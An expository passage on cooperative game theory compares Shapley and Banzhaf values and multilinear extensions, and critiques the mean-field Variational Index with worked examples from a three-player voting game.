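In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue that the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf value measure different things, although they look like two versions of one calculation. On their account, the Shapley–Shubik index estimates P-power, a voter's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, while the Banzhaf value measures I-power, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes.

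The case for measuring influence is that most voting bodies take actions whose consequences the winners can't split among themselves. A pollution law, for example, affects the members who opposed it as well as those who supported it. Coleman objected to the Shapley–Shubik index on these grounds. Dividing a prize also requires binding deals, which members can't make under a secret ballot, even though they still have power when they vote in secret.

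A fixed total also hides differences between voting rules. In a committee of five, each member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5 under both simple majority and unanimity. Each member's Banzhaf value is 3/8 under simple majority but only 1/16 under unanimity, where a single member can rarely get a proposal passed.

Influence can still be worth money to someone who cares about the result. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider who gains £1 million if a proposal passes, loses £1 million if it fails, and knows only the voting rule. Controlling one member's vote raises the outsider's expected payoff by that member's Banzhaf value in millions of pounds. In the A-B-C game, A's vote would be worth up to £750,000 and B's up to £250,000. These sums depend on the outsider's stake, and no prize changes hands among the voters.

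The case for measuring shares is strongest when the winners have something to divide, because counting swings then gives some coalitions too much weight. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1980 that a coalition counts towards three scores if any one of three members could bring it down, but towards only one if it depends on a single member. In the A-B-C game, {A, B} counts for both A and B, but {A, B, C} counts only for A, which would make no sense if every winning coalition had the same prize to divide.

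Felsenthal and Machover agree that the Banzhaf value is a poor measure of shares, but reply that Barry misunderstood its purpose, because the probabilities it measures are not shares of anything. They also note that the measure of "decisiveness" Barry went on to propose is half the Banzhaf value when all combinations of votes are equally likely.

The Shapley–Shubik index can measure influence as well as a voter's share of a prize. Napel describes voters who choose a policy on a scale, such as a tax rate, instead of accepting or rejecting a fixed proposal. Under simple majority, the only policy that no alternative can defeat is the one favoured by the weighted median voter. If the voters' favourite policies are independent draws from the same distribution, every ordering of the voters along the scale is equally likely. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is then the probability that the group adopts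 that voter's favourite policy. Voters in this model can negotiate the content of the proposal, but they do not divide a prize.

In 1977, Philip Straffin published a different derivation of the index as a measure of influence, in which all voters have the same unknown probability of voting yes. Felsenthal and Machover object that this treats voters as clones, and so assumes more than the voting rule implies. But independent coin tosses are an assumption too, because they rule out any tendency for voters to agree. Penrose defended random voting in 1952 on the ground that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict. That is a good reason to be unsure how each person will vote, but not to assume that people vote independently.

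## One function that gives both values

The Banzhaf value assumes that each of the other players joins with probability 1/2. If the probabilities can vary, the game becomes a function that yields both the Banzhaf and the Shapley value. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced this function. Suppose each player i joins independently with probability xᵢ. A coalition S then forms with a probability equal to the product of xᵢ for its members and 1 − xⱼ for everyone else. The multilinear extension f(x) is the expected value of the coalition that forms:

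f(x) = Σ v(S) × Π xᵢ × Π (1 − xⱼ)

The sum runs over all coalitions S, the first product over the players in S and the second over the players outside it. When every probability is 0 or 1, only one coalition can form and f(x) is its value, so f includes every value of v.

In the A-B-C game, let a, b and c be the probabilities that A, B and C vote yes. A proposal passes if A and at least one of the others support it, so

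f(a, b, c) = a(b + c − bc)

Multiplying this out gives ab + ac − abc, which has the same form as the sum of unanimity games u_AB + u_AC − u_ABC. The two forms match in every game, because the expected value of u_T is the probability that all the members of T join.

"Multilinear" means that f changes along a straight line when one probability varies and the others stay fixed. For player i, the slope of that line is the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, which equals f with xᵢ = 1 minus f with xᵢ = 0. In *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021) write this difference as a sum over the coalitions S without i. Each term is v(S with i) − v(S) multiplied by the probability that, of the other players, exactly the members of S join. The derivative is therefore i's expected marginal contribution when the others join independently with their own probabilities.

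In the A-B-C game, A's derivative is b + c − bc, the probability that at least one of B and C votes yes. B's is a(1 − c), the probability that A votes yes and C votes no, which is the only case where B's vote matters. C's is a(1 − b).

### The midpoint and the diagonal

If every probability is 1/2, all the coalitions that i could join are equally likely, so the derivative at this point is i's Banzhaf value.

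Owen used this result to analyse games built from smaller games, such as a US presidential election, where voters decide each state and the states decide the outcome. By the chain rule, a voter's derivative is their derivative within their state times the state's derivative in the electoral college. Suppose there are three states with three voters each, and simple majorities decide at both levels. A voter is decisive in their state half the time, and the state is decisive half the time, so the voter's Banzhaf value is 1/4.

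The Shapley value requires more than one point. Let everyone have the same probability t, and write fᵢ(t) for player i's derivative. The points where all the probabilities are equal form the diagonal of the cube of possible probabilities, running from t = 0 to t = 1. For a coalition S of s players, the chance that exactly its members join is t^s(1 − t)^(n−s−1), so

fᵢ(t) = Σ t^s(1 − t)^(n−s−1) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

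Now suppose that each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t, so i's expected marginal contribution is fᵢ(t). Averaging over i's own arrival time gives the Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = ∫₀¹ fᵢ(t) dt

Direct calculation gives the same answer, because the integral of t^s(1 − t)^(n−s−1) from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in the coalition formula.

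In the A-B-C game, A's derivative on the diagonal is 2t − t², and B and C each have t(1 − t).

| Probability t | A's derivative | B's and C's derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7/16 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 15/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row for t = 1/2 contains the Banzhaf values. Integrating over all t gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for A and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for B and C, which are the Shapley values. The last row contains the leave-one-out scores, because everyone else is certain to join when t = 1. The first row shows what each player achieves alone.

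The Shapley and Banzhaf values divide the multipliers c_T differently because they use the derivatives along the diagonal differently. The unanimity game on T contributes c_T × t^(|T|−1) to the derivative for each member of T. The Banzhaf value evaluates this at t = 1/2, which gives each member c_T/2^(|T|−1), while the Shapley value integrates it from 0 to 1, which gives c_T/|T|.

Efficiency has a similar explanation. The players' derivatives at t add up to the rate at which f increases along the diagonal. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total increase, from v(∅) = 0 to v(N), so the Shapley values must add up to v(N). The Banzhaf values add up to the rate at the midpoint, which can be higher or lower than v(N). In the A-B-C game, f on the diagonal is 2t² − t³ and its slope is 4t − 3t², so the three Banzhaf values add up to 5/4, the slope at t = 1/2.

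Bian and colleagues use the same game, recast as a classifier with three yes-or-no features, to argue that efficiency can be a hindrance. The Banzhaf values have the same 3:1:1 ratio as the players' swing counts, while the Shapley values have a ratio of 4:1:1. But the argument assumes that every swing should count equally. Someone who thinks nearly empty and nearly full coalitions deserve more weight has no reason to expect 3:1:1.

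### Semivalues and other choices of probability

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are both semivalues. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, define these as the attributions that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except possibly efficiency. They also require the dummy-player axiom, and that no player gets a negative score in a monotone game. Freixas (2010), in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*, gives their result for a fixed set of players. Every semivalue has the form

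ψᵢ(v) = Σ p_s × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where p_s is the weight on each coalition of s other players. The weights can't be negative, and over all the coalitions i could join they must add up to 1. Any weights that meet these conditions define a semivalue, and the Shapley value is the only efficient one.

With three players, the conditions require the weights p₀, p₁ and p₂ to satisfy p₀ + 2p₁ + p₂ = 1, so choosing two of them determines the third. In the A-B-C game, A scores 1 − p₀, and B and C score p₁ each.

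A binomial semivalue uses the same joining probability p for every player, so its weights are p^s(1 − p)^(n−s−1). Freixas shows that player i's score is the derivative fᵢ(p). The Banzhaf value is the binomial semivalue with p = 1/2. The Shapley value is the equally weighted average of the binomial semivalues over all p from 0 to 1, and with three or more players it isn't itself a binomial semivalue.

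Some semivalues aren't mixtures of binomial ones. In a three-player game, for example, one semivalue puts all its weight on coalitions of exactly one other player. No mixture can do this, because any p strictly between 0 and 1 gives some weight to the empty coalition, and p = 0 and p = 1 give no weight to coalitions of one player.

An analyst may have practical reasons to choose a p other than 1/2. Hu (2020), in *A Theory of Dichotomous Valuation with Applications to Variable Selection*, treats the candidate explanatory variables in a statistical model as players. With 100 candidates, the Banzhaf value mostly measures each variable's contribution to models that contain about 50 others. If only five or so belong in the model, Hu considers this unrealistic and proposes choosing p to match the expected size of the model. With p = 0.05, the average model would have five variables. However, the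 analyst may not know the right size in advance.

*Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) studies the wider class of probabilistic values, in which a player's weights can depend on which players are in the coalition as well as how many. Giving players different joining probabilities, which means moving off the diagonal, generally produces a value of this kind.

### Independent voters and a shared unknown probability

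In voting, the two values correspond to different assumptions about how likely people are to vote yes. If all voters have the same probability t of voting yes, and t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then the probability that voter i is decisive is the average of fᵢ(t), which is the Shapley–Shubik index. If each voter has a separate probability, drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, then the probability that voter i is decisive is the Banzhaf value. Philip Straffin derived the Shapley–Shubik index from a shared unknown probability in 1977, and his *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (2009) covers both indices.

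The second result holds even if no voter has a probability of exactly 1/2, because f is linear in each probability. When the probabilities are independent, averaging over them has the same effect as replacing each one with its mean, and the mean of a uniform draw is 1/2. The draws needn't be uniform, as long as each has a mean of 1/2. For example, one voter could be certain to vote yes on half of all proposals and no on the rest, while another always tosses a coin. Leech concludes in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* that the Shapley–Shubik index needs stronger conditions than the Banzhaf value, because everyone must draw their probability from a common uniform distribution.

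Weaker conditions are not necessarily more realistic. With 101 voters and simple majority rule, a voter's chance of breaking a tie is about 0.08 if everyone independently votes yes with probability 0.5, about 0.01 if the probability is 0.6, and about 0.00001 if it is 0.7. The Shapley–Shubik index averages this chance over all probabilities from 0 to 1 and gives each voter 1/101. The Banzhaf value assumes 0.5, so it can greatly overstate how often one vote matters if proposals differ in popularity and everyone's chance of voting yes changes with that popularity. But Felsenthal and Machover's objection that a shared probability treats voters as clones still applies.

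### What a vote reveals about the outcome

A voter's importance could also mean how much an observer learns about the result from their vote. Koster, Kurz, Lindner and Napel call their measure of this the prediction value. It is the expected value of v(S) given that player i is in S, minus the expected value given that i is not in S. In a vote, this is the probability that the proposal passes given that i votes yes, minus the probability that it passes given that i votes no.

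If votes are independent, learning i's vote reveals nothing about the others, so the prediction value equals the derivative of f. If each player also votes yes with probability 1/2, it equals the Banzhaf value. In the A-B-C game, the chance of passing is then 3/4 given that A voted yes and 0 given that A voted no. The difference, 3/4, is A's Banzhaf value.

The Shapley value does not have this interpretation. Suppose the voters share an unknown probability t of voting yes, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If B votes yes, the proposal is more likely to be popular, so the others are more likely to have voted yes too. The chance of passing is 2/3 if B votes yes and 1/6 if B votes no, so B's prediction value is 1/2, but B's Shapley value is only 1/6. If we add a fourth player D with no votes, D's opinion has a prediction value of 11/30, although D's Shapley value is 0.

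Changing the probabilities of the coalitions can't remove this mismatch. For the prediction value to be a weighted average of i's marginal contributions in every game, i's choice must be independent of the others' choices. If this holds for every player, all the choices are independent. In a three-player game, the weight on the empty coalition times the weight on the coalition of both others must then equal the product of the two remaining weights, but for the Shapley value these products are 1/9 and 1/36. A similar mismatch occurs with more than three players, so the Shapley value measures influence under Straffin's shared-probability model but not information.

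### How far apart the two values are

Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, measures the distance between attributions across all games with n players. The method applies two attributions to every unanimity game, squares the difference between each player's two scores, and adds up the squares. Since each member's scores in a unanimity game on m players are 1/m and 1/2^(m−1), the squared distance between the Shapley and Banzhaf values is

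Σ C(n, m) × m × (1/2^(m−1) − 1/m)²

where m runs from 1 to n and C(n, m) is the number of coalitions of size m. Equal division of v(N) is a useful comparison. These are the squared distances from the Shapley value:

| Players | Banzhaf value | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 4.83 |
| 12 | 386 | 420 |
| 13 | 806 | 762 |

The Banzhaf value is close to the Shapley value only in small games, though Feys calls the two "structurally close". With four players, the squared distance from the Shapley value is about 33 times as large for equal division as for the Banzhaf value. With 13 players, the Banzhaf value is farther from the Shapley value than equal division is. As the number of players n grows, the Banzhaf value's squared distance approaches 2ⁿ⁺¹/n, twice that of equal division.

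Feys also asks how much of the difference between the two values is a move towards equal division. The share is about 1% with four players and approaches one half as the number of players grows. This share describes the direction of the difference, so 1% doesn't mean the values are 99% alike.

In large games, much of the distance between the Banzhaf and Shapley values comes from the Banzhaf value's low totals. Most coalitions in a 20-player game have around ten members, and the Banzhaf values in a unanimity game on ten players add up to only about 0.02. By Feys's measure, the Banzhaf value is therefore almost as far from the Shapley value as a rule that gives everyone 0 is. But in such a unanimity game, both values give the ten members equal scores and everyone else 0, so they rank the players identically. Their rankings can differ only in games that combine unanimity games of different sizes,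 where the different discounts can change which player ranks higher.

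## The mean-field alternative and its fixed-point equation

The Banzhaf and Shapley values use joining probabilities that do not depend on v. In *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games, with Applications to Valuation Problems* (ICLR 2022), Bian and colleagues instead derive the probabilities from the game, so that players who add more to coalitions are more likely to join them. They start with a distribution over coalitions that favours valuable ones, find the independent joining probabilities that fit it best, and turn each player's probability into a score.

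### Turning values into probabilities

The coalition distribution gives each coalition S the probability

p(S) = exp(v(S)/T)/Z

Here T is a positive number called the temperature, and Z is the sum of exp(v(S)/T) over all 2ⁿ coalitions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, in which states with lower energy are more likely, and here the energy is −v(S). At high temperatures all coalitions are almost equally likely, while at low temperatures nearly all the probability is on the coalitions with the highest value.

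Bian and colleagues justify the formula with an argument that the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed in 1957. Suppose we know the average value μ of the coalitions that form, but nothing else about how likely each one is. Many distributions have this average. Jaynes's principle is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, because any other choice would assume information we don't have. Entropy, −Σ p(S) log p(S), measures how spread out the probabilities are.

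The calculation uses one multiplier for each constraint. Maximising entropy while keeping the total probability at 1 and the average value at μ gives

log p(S) = λv(S) − c

with the same λ and c for every coalition. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ makes the average equal μ. Writing λ as 1/T gives the coalition distribution.

In the A-B-C game at T = 1, a winning coalition is e ≈ 2.718 times as likely as a losing one. There are three winning and five losing coalitions, so Z = 5 + 3e ≈ 13.15. Each winning coalition has probability 0.207, and each losing one has probability 0.076. A proposal passes with probability 0.620, compared with 0.375 when everyone tosses a coin.

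The players no longer act independently. If C is in the coalition, B joins with probability 0.5, because B then adds nothing, with or without A. If C is out, B joins with probability 0.65. B and C are substitutes, and each is less likely to join when the other is in, while A and B tend to join together.

### The best fit with independent players

Bian and colleagues see attribution as a decoupling problem, because giving each player a separate score requires simplifying how the players depend on each other. They replace the coalition distribution p with a product distribution q, in which each player i joins independently with probability xᵢ. This is a mean-field approximation, a term from physics for replacing the influence of many particles on one another with its average.

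They choose x to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is the average of log[q(S)/p(S)] when q generates the coalitions. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Since log p(S) = v(S)/T − log Z, and the average of v(S) under q is the multilinear extension f(x), the divergence is

log Z − f(x)/T − H(x)

where H(x) is the entropy of q:

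H(x) = −Σ [xᵢ log xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − xᵢ)]

Z doesn't depend on x, so minimising the divergence means maximising f(x)/T + H(x). f(x)/T is larger when the joining probabilities make valuable coalitions likely, and the entropy H(x) is larger when the probabilities are closer to 1/2. Lowering T gives more weight to value relative to entropy.

At a maximum, the derivative with respect to each xᵢ is 0. If fᵢ(x) is the derivative of f for player i, this condition is

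fᵢ(x)/T − log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)] = 0

Solving for xᵢ gives the fixed-point equation

xᵢ = σ(fᵢ(x)/T)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 1/2, positive numbers into higher probabilities and negative numbers into lower ones.

If the other players in the coalition are exactly the members of S, the odds that i has joined too are p(S with i)/p(S) under the coalition distribution, so the logarithm of those odds is i's marginal contribution to S divided by T. The fixed-point equation uses the same rule but replaces the marginal contribution to a known coalition with the expected marginal contribution, fᵢ(x). That expectation depends on the other players' joining probabilities, which depend in turn on xᵢ, so all n equations must hold at once.

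### Updating the probabilities

The algorithm starts with the same joining probability for every player, usually 1/2. In each round, it calculates fᵢ(x) for every player from the current probabilities and then replaces all the probabilities simultaneously with σ(fᵢ(x)/T). After K rounds, player i's K-step variational value is

T log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)]

This formula reverses the sigmoid. The K-step value is therefore fᵢ(x) calculated from the probabilities at the end of round K − 1.

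The Variational Index is the score at the x that minimizes the divergence. Bian and colleagues define it without the factor T, but including T keeps it on the same scale as the K-step values and makes no difference at T = 1. In some games the fixed-point equation has several solutions, and the algorithm may reach one that doesn't minimize the divergence. In practice, Bian and colleagues use the name for the score at whichever solution the algorithm reaches.

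A more traditional mean-field algorithm updates one player at a time. In the A-B-C game at T = 1, one round of updates to A, B and C in that order, starting from 1/2, would give B a score of 0.340 and C a score of 0.282, although B and C are interchangeable. Updating all the players simultaneously avoids this. The 2021 version of the paper calls the simultaneous update gradient ascent, but the 2022 version calls it fixed-point iteration. The later name is more accurate, because the update sets each probability to the value that would be best if the other players' probabilities stayed the same, rather than taking a step in the direction of the gradient.

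For the A-B-C game, the derivatives at joining probabilities a, b and c are b + c − bc for A, a(1 − c) for B and a(1 − b) for C. At T = 1, the algorithm gives these results:

| Round | A's score | B's and C's scores | A's joining probability | B's and C's joining probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.679 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.574 |
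| 3 | 0.818 | 0.295 | 0.694 | 0.573 |
| Limit | 0.818 | 0.296 | 0.694 | 0.573 |
| Coalition distribution | – | – | 0.696 | 0.565 |

A's score rises in the second round because B and C are now more likely to join, which makes A more likely to find a partner. B's score rises from 0.250 to 0.297 because the greater chance that A is present outweighs the greater chance that C has already joined and made B redundant. In the limit, A's score is 2.8 times B's, compared with three times for the Banzhaf value and four times for the Shapley value.

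### Comparing the fit with the exact probabilities

The last row of the table gives the exact probability that each player belongs to a coalition drawn from the coalition distribution. For A, the limit (0.694) is much closer to the exact value (0.696) than the value after one round (0.679). But for B and C, the value after one round (0.562) is closer to the exact value (0.565) than the limit (0.573).

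The limit is too high for B partly because of the independence assumption. B adds something only when A has joined and C hasn't. This has probability 0.283 in the coalition distribution, where A and C tend to join together, but 0.296 in the fitted product distribution. Applying the sigmoid to an average raises B's probability further. B should join with probability σ(1) = 0.731 when it adds something and 0.5 otherwise. Because the sigmoid flattens as its input rises from 0 to 1, its value at B's average contribution is higher than the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each applies.

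For A, the two errors nearly cancel. In the coalition distribution, B and C tend to replace each other, so at least one of them is present with probability 0.848. Under the product distribution, this probability is 0.818, which lowers A's joining probability, but applying the sigmoid to the average raises it. After one round, errors offset each other in a similar way for B, because the Banzhaf value of 0.250 understates how often B is needed.

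More rounds do lower the divergence that the algorithm is designed to reduce, from 0.122 at the start to 0.0295 after one round and 0.0286 in the limit. Almost all the improvement comes from the first round, whose scores are the Banzhaf values. At T = 1 this game has only one fixed point, so no independent joining probabilities could give a divergence below 0.0286.

Bian and colleagues mention that one could reverse the divergence, averaging log[p(S)/q(S)] over coalitions drawn from p instead of q. The best product distribution would then have exactly the same individual joining probabilities as p, which in this game are 0.696 for A and 0.565 each for B and C. At T = 1, the corresponding scores would be 0.828 for A and 0.263 each for B and C. So someone who accepts the coalition distribution and wants to approximate it with independent players still has to choose between at least two sets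 of scores.

### How the Banzhaf and Shapley values return

With K = 1, the K-step value is fᵢ(x) at the starting point, which is the Banzhaf value if every player starts at 1/2. The temperature T affects the joining probabilities after the first round but not the scores, because multiplying by T cancels the earlier division by T.

When one round starts with all players at the same probability t, player i gets a score of fᵢ(t). The average of these scores over t from 0 to 1 is player i's Shapley value. Averaging the resulting joining probabilities and then converting that average into a score would generally give a different value, because the sigmoid isn't linear.

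Bian and colleagues conclude that both classical values approximate the Variational Index by taking one step towards it, and that this confirms that using them is rational. But one step from any starting point gives the derivative of f at that point, and starting every player at 1 gives leave-one-out. So if being one step from the Variational Index supports the Banzhaf value, it supports leave-one-out equally.

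A better reason to start at 1/2 is that entropy is greatest there, and that it gives the exact coalition distribution at infinite temperature. No similar reason supports the average that produces the Shapley value. To fit the coalition distribution from several starting points, one would run the algorithm to the end from each and keep the best result rather than average the first steps.

The coalition distribution can also produce scores without treating players as independent. *Mathematical Game Theory* (Faigle, 2020) defines a Boltzmann value as the expected change in v when player i leaves the coalition if already in it, or joins if not. In the A-B-C game at T = 1, this is −0.39 for A and −0.13 each for B and C. The scores are negative because the distribution already tends to include players where they are useful, so switching a player in or out lowers v on average. Their sizes have the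 same 3:1:1 ratio as the Banzhaf values. The two sets of scores are proportional in any simple game at any finite temperature, because every swing contributes the same amount. Faigle points out that such a value need not be additive, because the probabilities change with v.

### Why valuable coalitions should be more likely

The construction assumes that a coalition is more likely to form the higher its value. Bian and colleagues adopt this assumption at the outset, when they consider only distributions in which p(S) rises with v(S). They do justify making the relationship exponential rather than, for example, proportional to 1 + |v(S)|, by arguing that the exponential form has maximum entropy and so makes the fewest assumptions, in the spirit of Occam's razor. They add that many physical systems move towards maximum entropy over time.

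That answer explains the form of the distribution only if we already accept the constraint on average value. If we know only that the probabilities add up to 1, maximum entropy makes every coalition equally likely, which leads to the Banzhaf value. If we also know the average size of the coalitions, but not their average value, each player joins independently with the same probability, which leads to a binomial semivalue. Maximum entropy doesn't determine which average to constrain, so value affects the probabilities only because Bian and colleagues put it in the constraint.

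*Values for Markovian Coalition Processes* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2012) describes a process by which valuable coalitions could become more common. The coalition starts empty. At each step, the process picks a player at random and proposes a switch, adding the player if they are outside the coalition and removing them if they are inside it. The switch always happens if it raises v. If it changes v by d ≤ 0, it happens with probability exp(d/T). Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues introduced this procedure in 1953 to simulate physical systems.

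In the A-B-C game at T = 1, suppose the process picks A. If the current coalition is {B}, A joins for certain. If it is {A, B}, A leaves with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. Moves in the two directions balance when {A, B} occurs e times as often as {B}, as it does in the coalition distribution. The same balance holds for every pair of coalitions that differ by one player, so in the long run the process visits each coalition S with probability exp(v(S)/T)/Z.

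This describes how the distribution could arise, but it assumes behaviour that is odd for people with their own interests. Players respond to the coalition's total value, not to what they would receive. C always joins {A, B} when picked, although C adds nothing and A and B would therefore have no reason to share anything with it. Faigle and Grabisch present the harmful moves as farsighted, because a temporary loss can lead to a better coalition. Faigle later writes that a society would have to offer incentives or rewards to make its members accept such losses.

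The process can also produce the Shapley value. Faigle and Grabisch add up the changes in v that each player causes by joining or leaving. If every new member strictly raises v and the temperature is close to 0, players join in random order and never leave, so each player's expected total is their Shapley value.

In machine learning, players usually don't form coalitions. Training examples don't join a dataset because they improve accuracy, and a model normally receives all of its input features at once. The coalition distribution can still be useful for giving more weight to subsets on which the model does well. But using it this way is a choice about which marginal contributions matter, like choosing the Banzhaf or Shapley weights, and the entropy argument doesn't determine that choice.

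### What fixes the average value

The derivation takes μ as known. Bian and colleagues say no more about where it comes from, and in their experiments they choose T by hand, from values between 0.1 and 1, so that the algorithm converges. Each choice of T implies a particular μ. As *A Predictive Theory of Games* notes for Boltzmann distributions in general, strengthening the preference for high payoffs can't lower the expected payoff or raise the entropy. In the A-B-C game, μ is the probability that a proposal passes:

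| Temperature T | Average value μ | A's Variational Index | B's and C's Variational Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.875 | 0.301 |

The first row contains the Banzhaf values, which are the scores in the limit as T grows without bound. The players' joining probabilities all approach 1/2 in this limit, but multiplying by T preserves the differences between their scores. Bian and colleagues' statement that all players become equally important therefore applies to the probabilities, not the scores.

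For a voting body, the record of past votes could supply μ. But such a record would normally also show how each member voted, and ignoring that information would conflict with the reason for using maximum entropy, which is to use everything known and add nothing. If 62% of proposals passed, T would be 1. If only a quarter passed, no positive temperature would fit, because the average is 0.375 when all coalitions are equally likely. T would have to be about −1.7, which makes each losing coalition more likely than each winning one. Faigle's version allows negative temperatures. Faigle and Grabisch state that some positive temperature fits any average strictly between the lowest and highest values of v, but this is false for averages at or below the plain average of v over all coalitions.

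With training data, there is no record of which subsets have formed, so μ can't be estimated from one. The temperature also has to match the units of v, so T = 1 is not a neutral default. Measuring accuracy in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies every v(S) by 100, and the temperature must then be 100 times as high to give the same joining probabilities.

*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) derives the same distribution without a known average, by maximising expected value plus T times entropy. T is then the amount of value that one unit of entropy is worth, and the average μ is a result instead of an input. However, someone still has to choose T and explain why a group of players, or an analyst studying them, should want entropy at all.

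As T approaches 0, the coalition distribution concentrates on the highest-value coalitions, which the same paper equates with the stable ones. The A-B-C game is a counterexample. {A, B} has the highest possible value, but C can break up any deal that gives B a share. The distribution depends only on each coalition's total value, while a coalition's stability also depends on how its members divide that value.

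## Properties and tests of the mean-field values

Bian and colleagues prove that K-step variational values satisfy the null-player and symmetry axioms, and a third they call marginalism, if every player starts with the same joining probability. Their marginalism axiom sounds like Young's condition on marginal contributions but is much weaker, and the values violate Young's condition from the second round on.

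### Which axioms hold in every round

A null player's expected marginal contribution is 0 whatever the other players' joining probabilities are, so the player scores 0 in every round. Symmetry follows by induction if interchangeable players start with equal probabilities. Two such players who begin a round with equal probabilities have equal expected marginal contributions, so they also end the round with equal probabilities. Bian and colleagues suggest that the starting probabilities could represent prior beliefs about what the players contribute, but if those beliefs differed, interchangeable players could get different scores after one round.

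The values also have two properties that aren't in the theorem. A player who adds the same amount to every coalition scores exactly that amount, and no player in a monotone game gets a negative score. Both are true because each score is an average of the player's marginal contributions.

The weights in that average depend on v after the first round, so additivity fails. In the A-B-C game at T = 1, doubling every v(S) has the same effect on the joining probabilities as halving the temperature. A's Variational Index rises from 0.818 to 1.750, but additivity would require 1.636.

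### Marginalism and Young's condition

Young's condition applies to one player at a time, whereas Bian and colleagues' marginalism applies only when every player has the same marginal contributions in two games. Such games can differ only by a constant, because the value of any coalition is v(∅) plus its members' marginal contributions as they join one by one. If v(∅) = 0 in both, the games are identical, and the axiom requires only that identical games produce the same scores.

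Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, call this property translation invariance, meaning that adding a constant to every v(S) leaves the scores unchanged. In a remark, Bian and colleagues describe their axiom as requiring a player's payoff to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. That is Young's condition, but their proof covers only the weaker condition.

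Two games with two players show the difference:

| Coalition | Value in game 1 | Value in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 |

In both games, player 1 adds 0 when it joins the empty coalition and 1 when it joins player 2, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1/2. The one-step variational value from a start of 1/2 equals the Banzhaf value, so it is also 1/2 in both games.

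The second round uses player 2's new joining probability, which depends on player 2's own contributions. At T = 1, player 2's first-round score is 0.5 in game 1 and 1.5 in game 2, so its joining probabilities are 0.62 and 0.82. Player 1 adds 1 exactly when player 2 is present, so player 1's two-step scores equal these probabilities. In the limit, player 1's scores are 0.66 and 0.85.

A player's Variational Index can change when another player finds a way to earn alone, even though the first player's marginal contributions stay the same. In the A-B-C game at T = 1, B's index rises from 0.296 to 0.401 if A can earn 10 alone. If C is the one who can earn 10 alone, B's index falls below 0.0001, because C becomes almost certain to join and B adds nothing when C is present. B's Shapley value stays at 1/6 in both cases. It is hard to see why one shareholder's private income should remove another's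 voting power, unless that income makes the first shareholder more likely to vote yes.

### Whether the scores need to add up

Bian and colleagues argue that satisfying more axioms is not essential for valuation problems, and give efficiency as an example. Their argument relies on the 3:1:1 ratio of swings in the A-B-C game, so it assumes the Banzhaf value's equal weighting of coalitions. The Variational Index doesn't follow that ratio exactly either, and at T = 1 its scores add up to 1.41 in a game worth 1.

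A better argument for dropping efficiency is that many machine-learning applications use only the ranking of the players, which doesn't require efficient scores. Li and colleagues note that people often regard efficiency as redundant in this case because it looks like a normalisation step. They also cite experiments in which semivalues other than the Shapley value often did better on practical tasks. But requiring efficiency along with the other axioms does more than rescale the scores, since it selects the Shapley weights. Other semivalues can rank the players differently, so the choice of attribution can still matter when only the ranking is used.

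### How the scores approach the Banzhaf values

As the temperature rises, the scores approach the Banzhaf values, and the first correction to this limit shows what the extra rounds do. When T is large, fᵢ(x)/T is close to 0 for every player. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 there, so player j's joining probability is about 1/2 + βⱼ/4T, where βⱼ is j's Banzhaf value. The effect on player i depends on the interaction between i and j, which is the amount by which j's presence changes i's marginal contribution:

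v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

Let Iᵢⱼ be the plain average of this quantity over all coalitions S of the other players. Then, at high temperatures,

score of i ≈ βᵢ + Σ Iᵢⱼβⱼ/4T

where the sum runs over the other players. The mean-field score therefore adds a bonus for complementing players with high Banzhaf values and a penalty for duplicating what they do.

In the A-B-C game, the average interaction is 1/2 between A and each of the other players, and −1/2 between B and C. At T = 2, the formula gives 0.781 for A and 0.281 each for B and C, close to the exact scores of 0.783 and 0.278. The temperature needed for a close match depends on the size of the interactions and on the number of players, because the correction is a sum over all the other players.

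### Two perfect substitutes at low temperatures

The penalty for duplication becomes severe at low temperatures. Suppose there are two players and any non-empty coalition is worth 1. Each player's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1/2. A player adds 1 only if the other is absent, so the fixed-point equations are x₁ = σ((1 − x₂)/T) and x₂ = σ((1 − x₁)/T).

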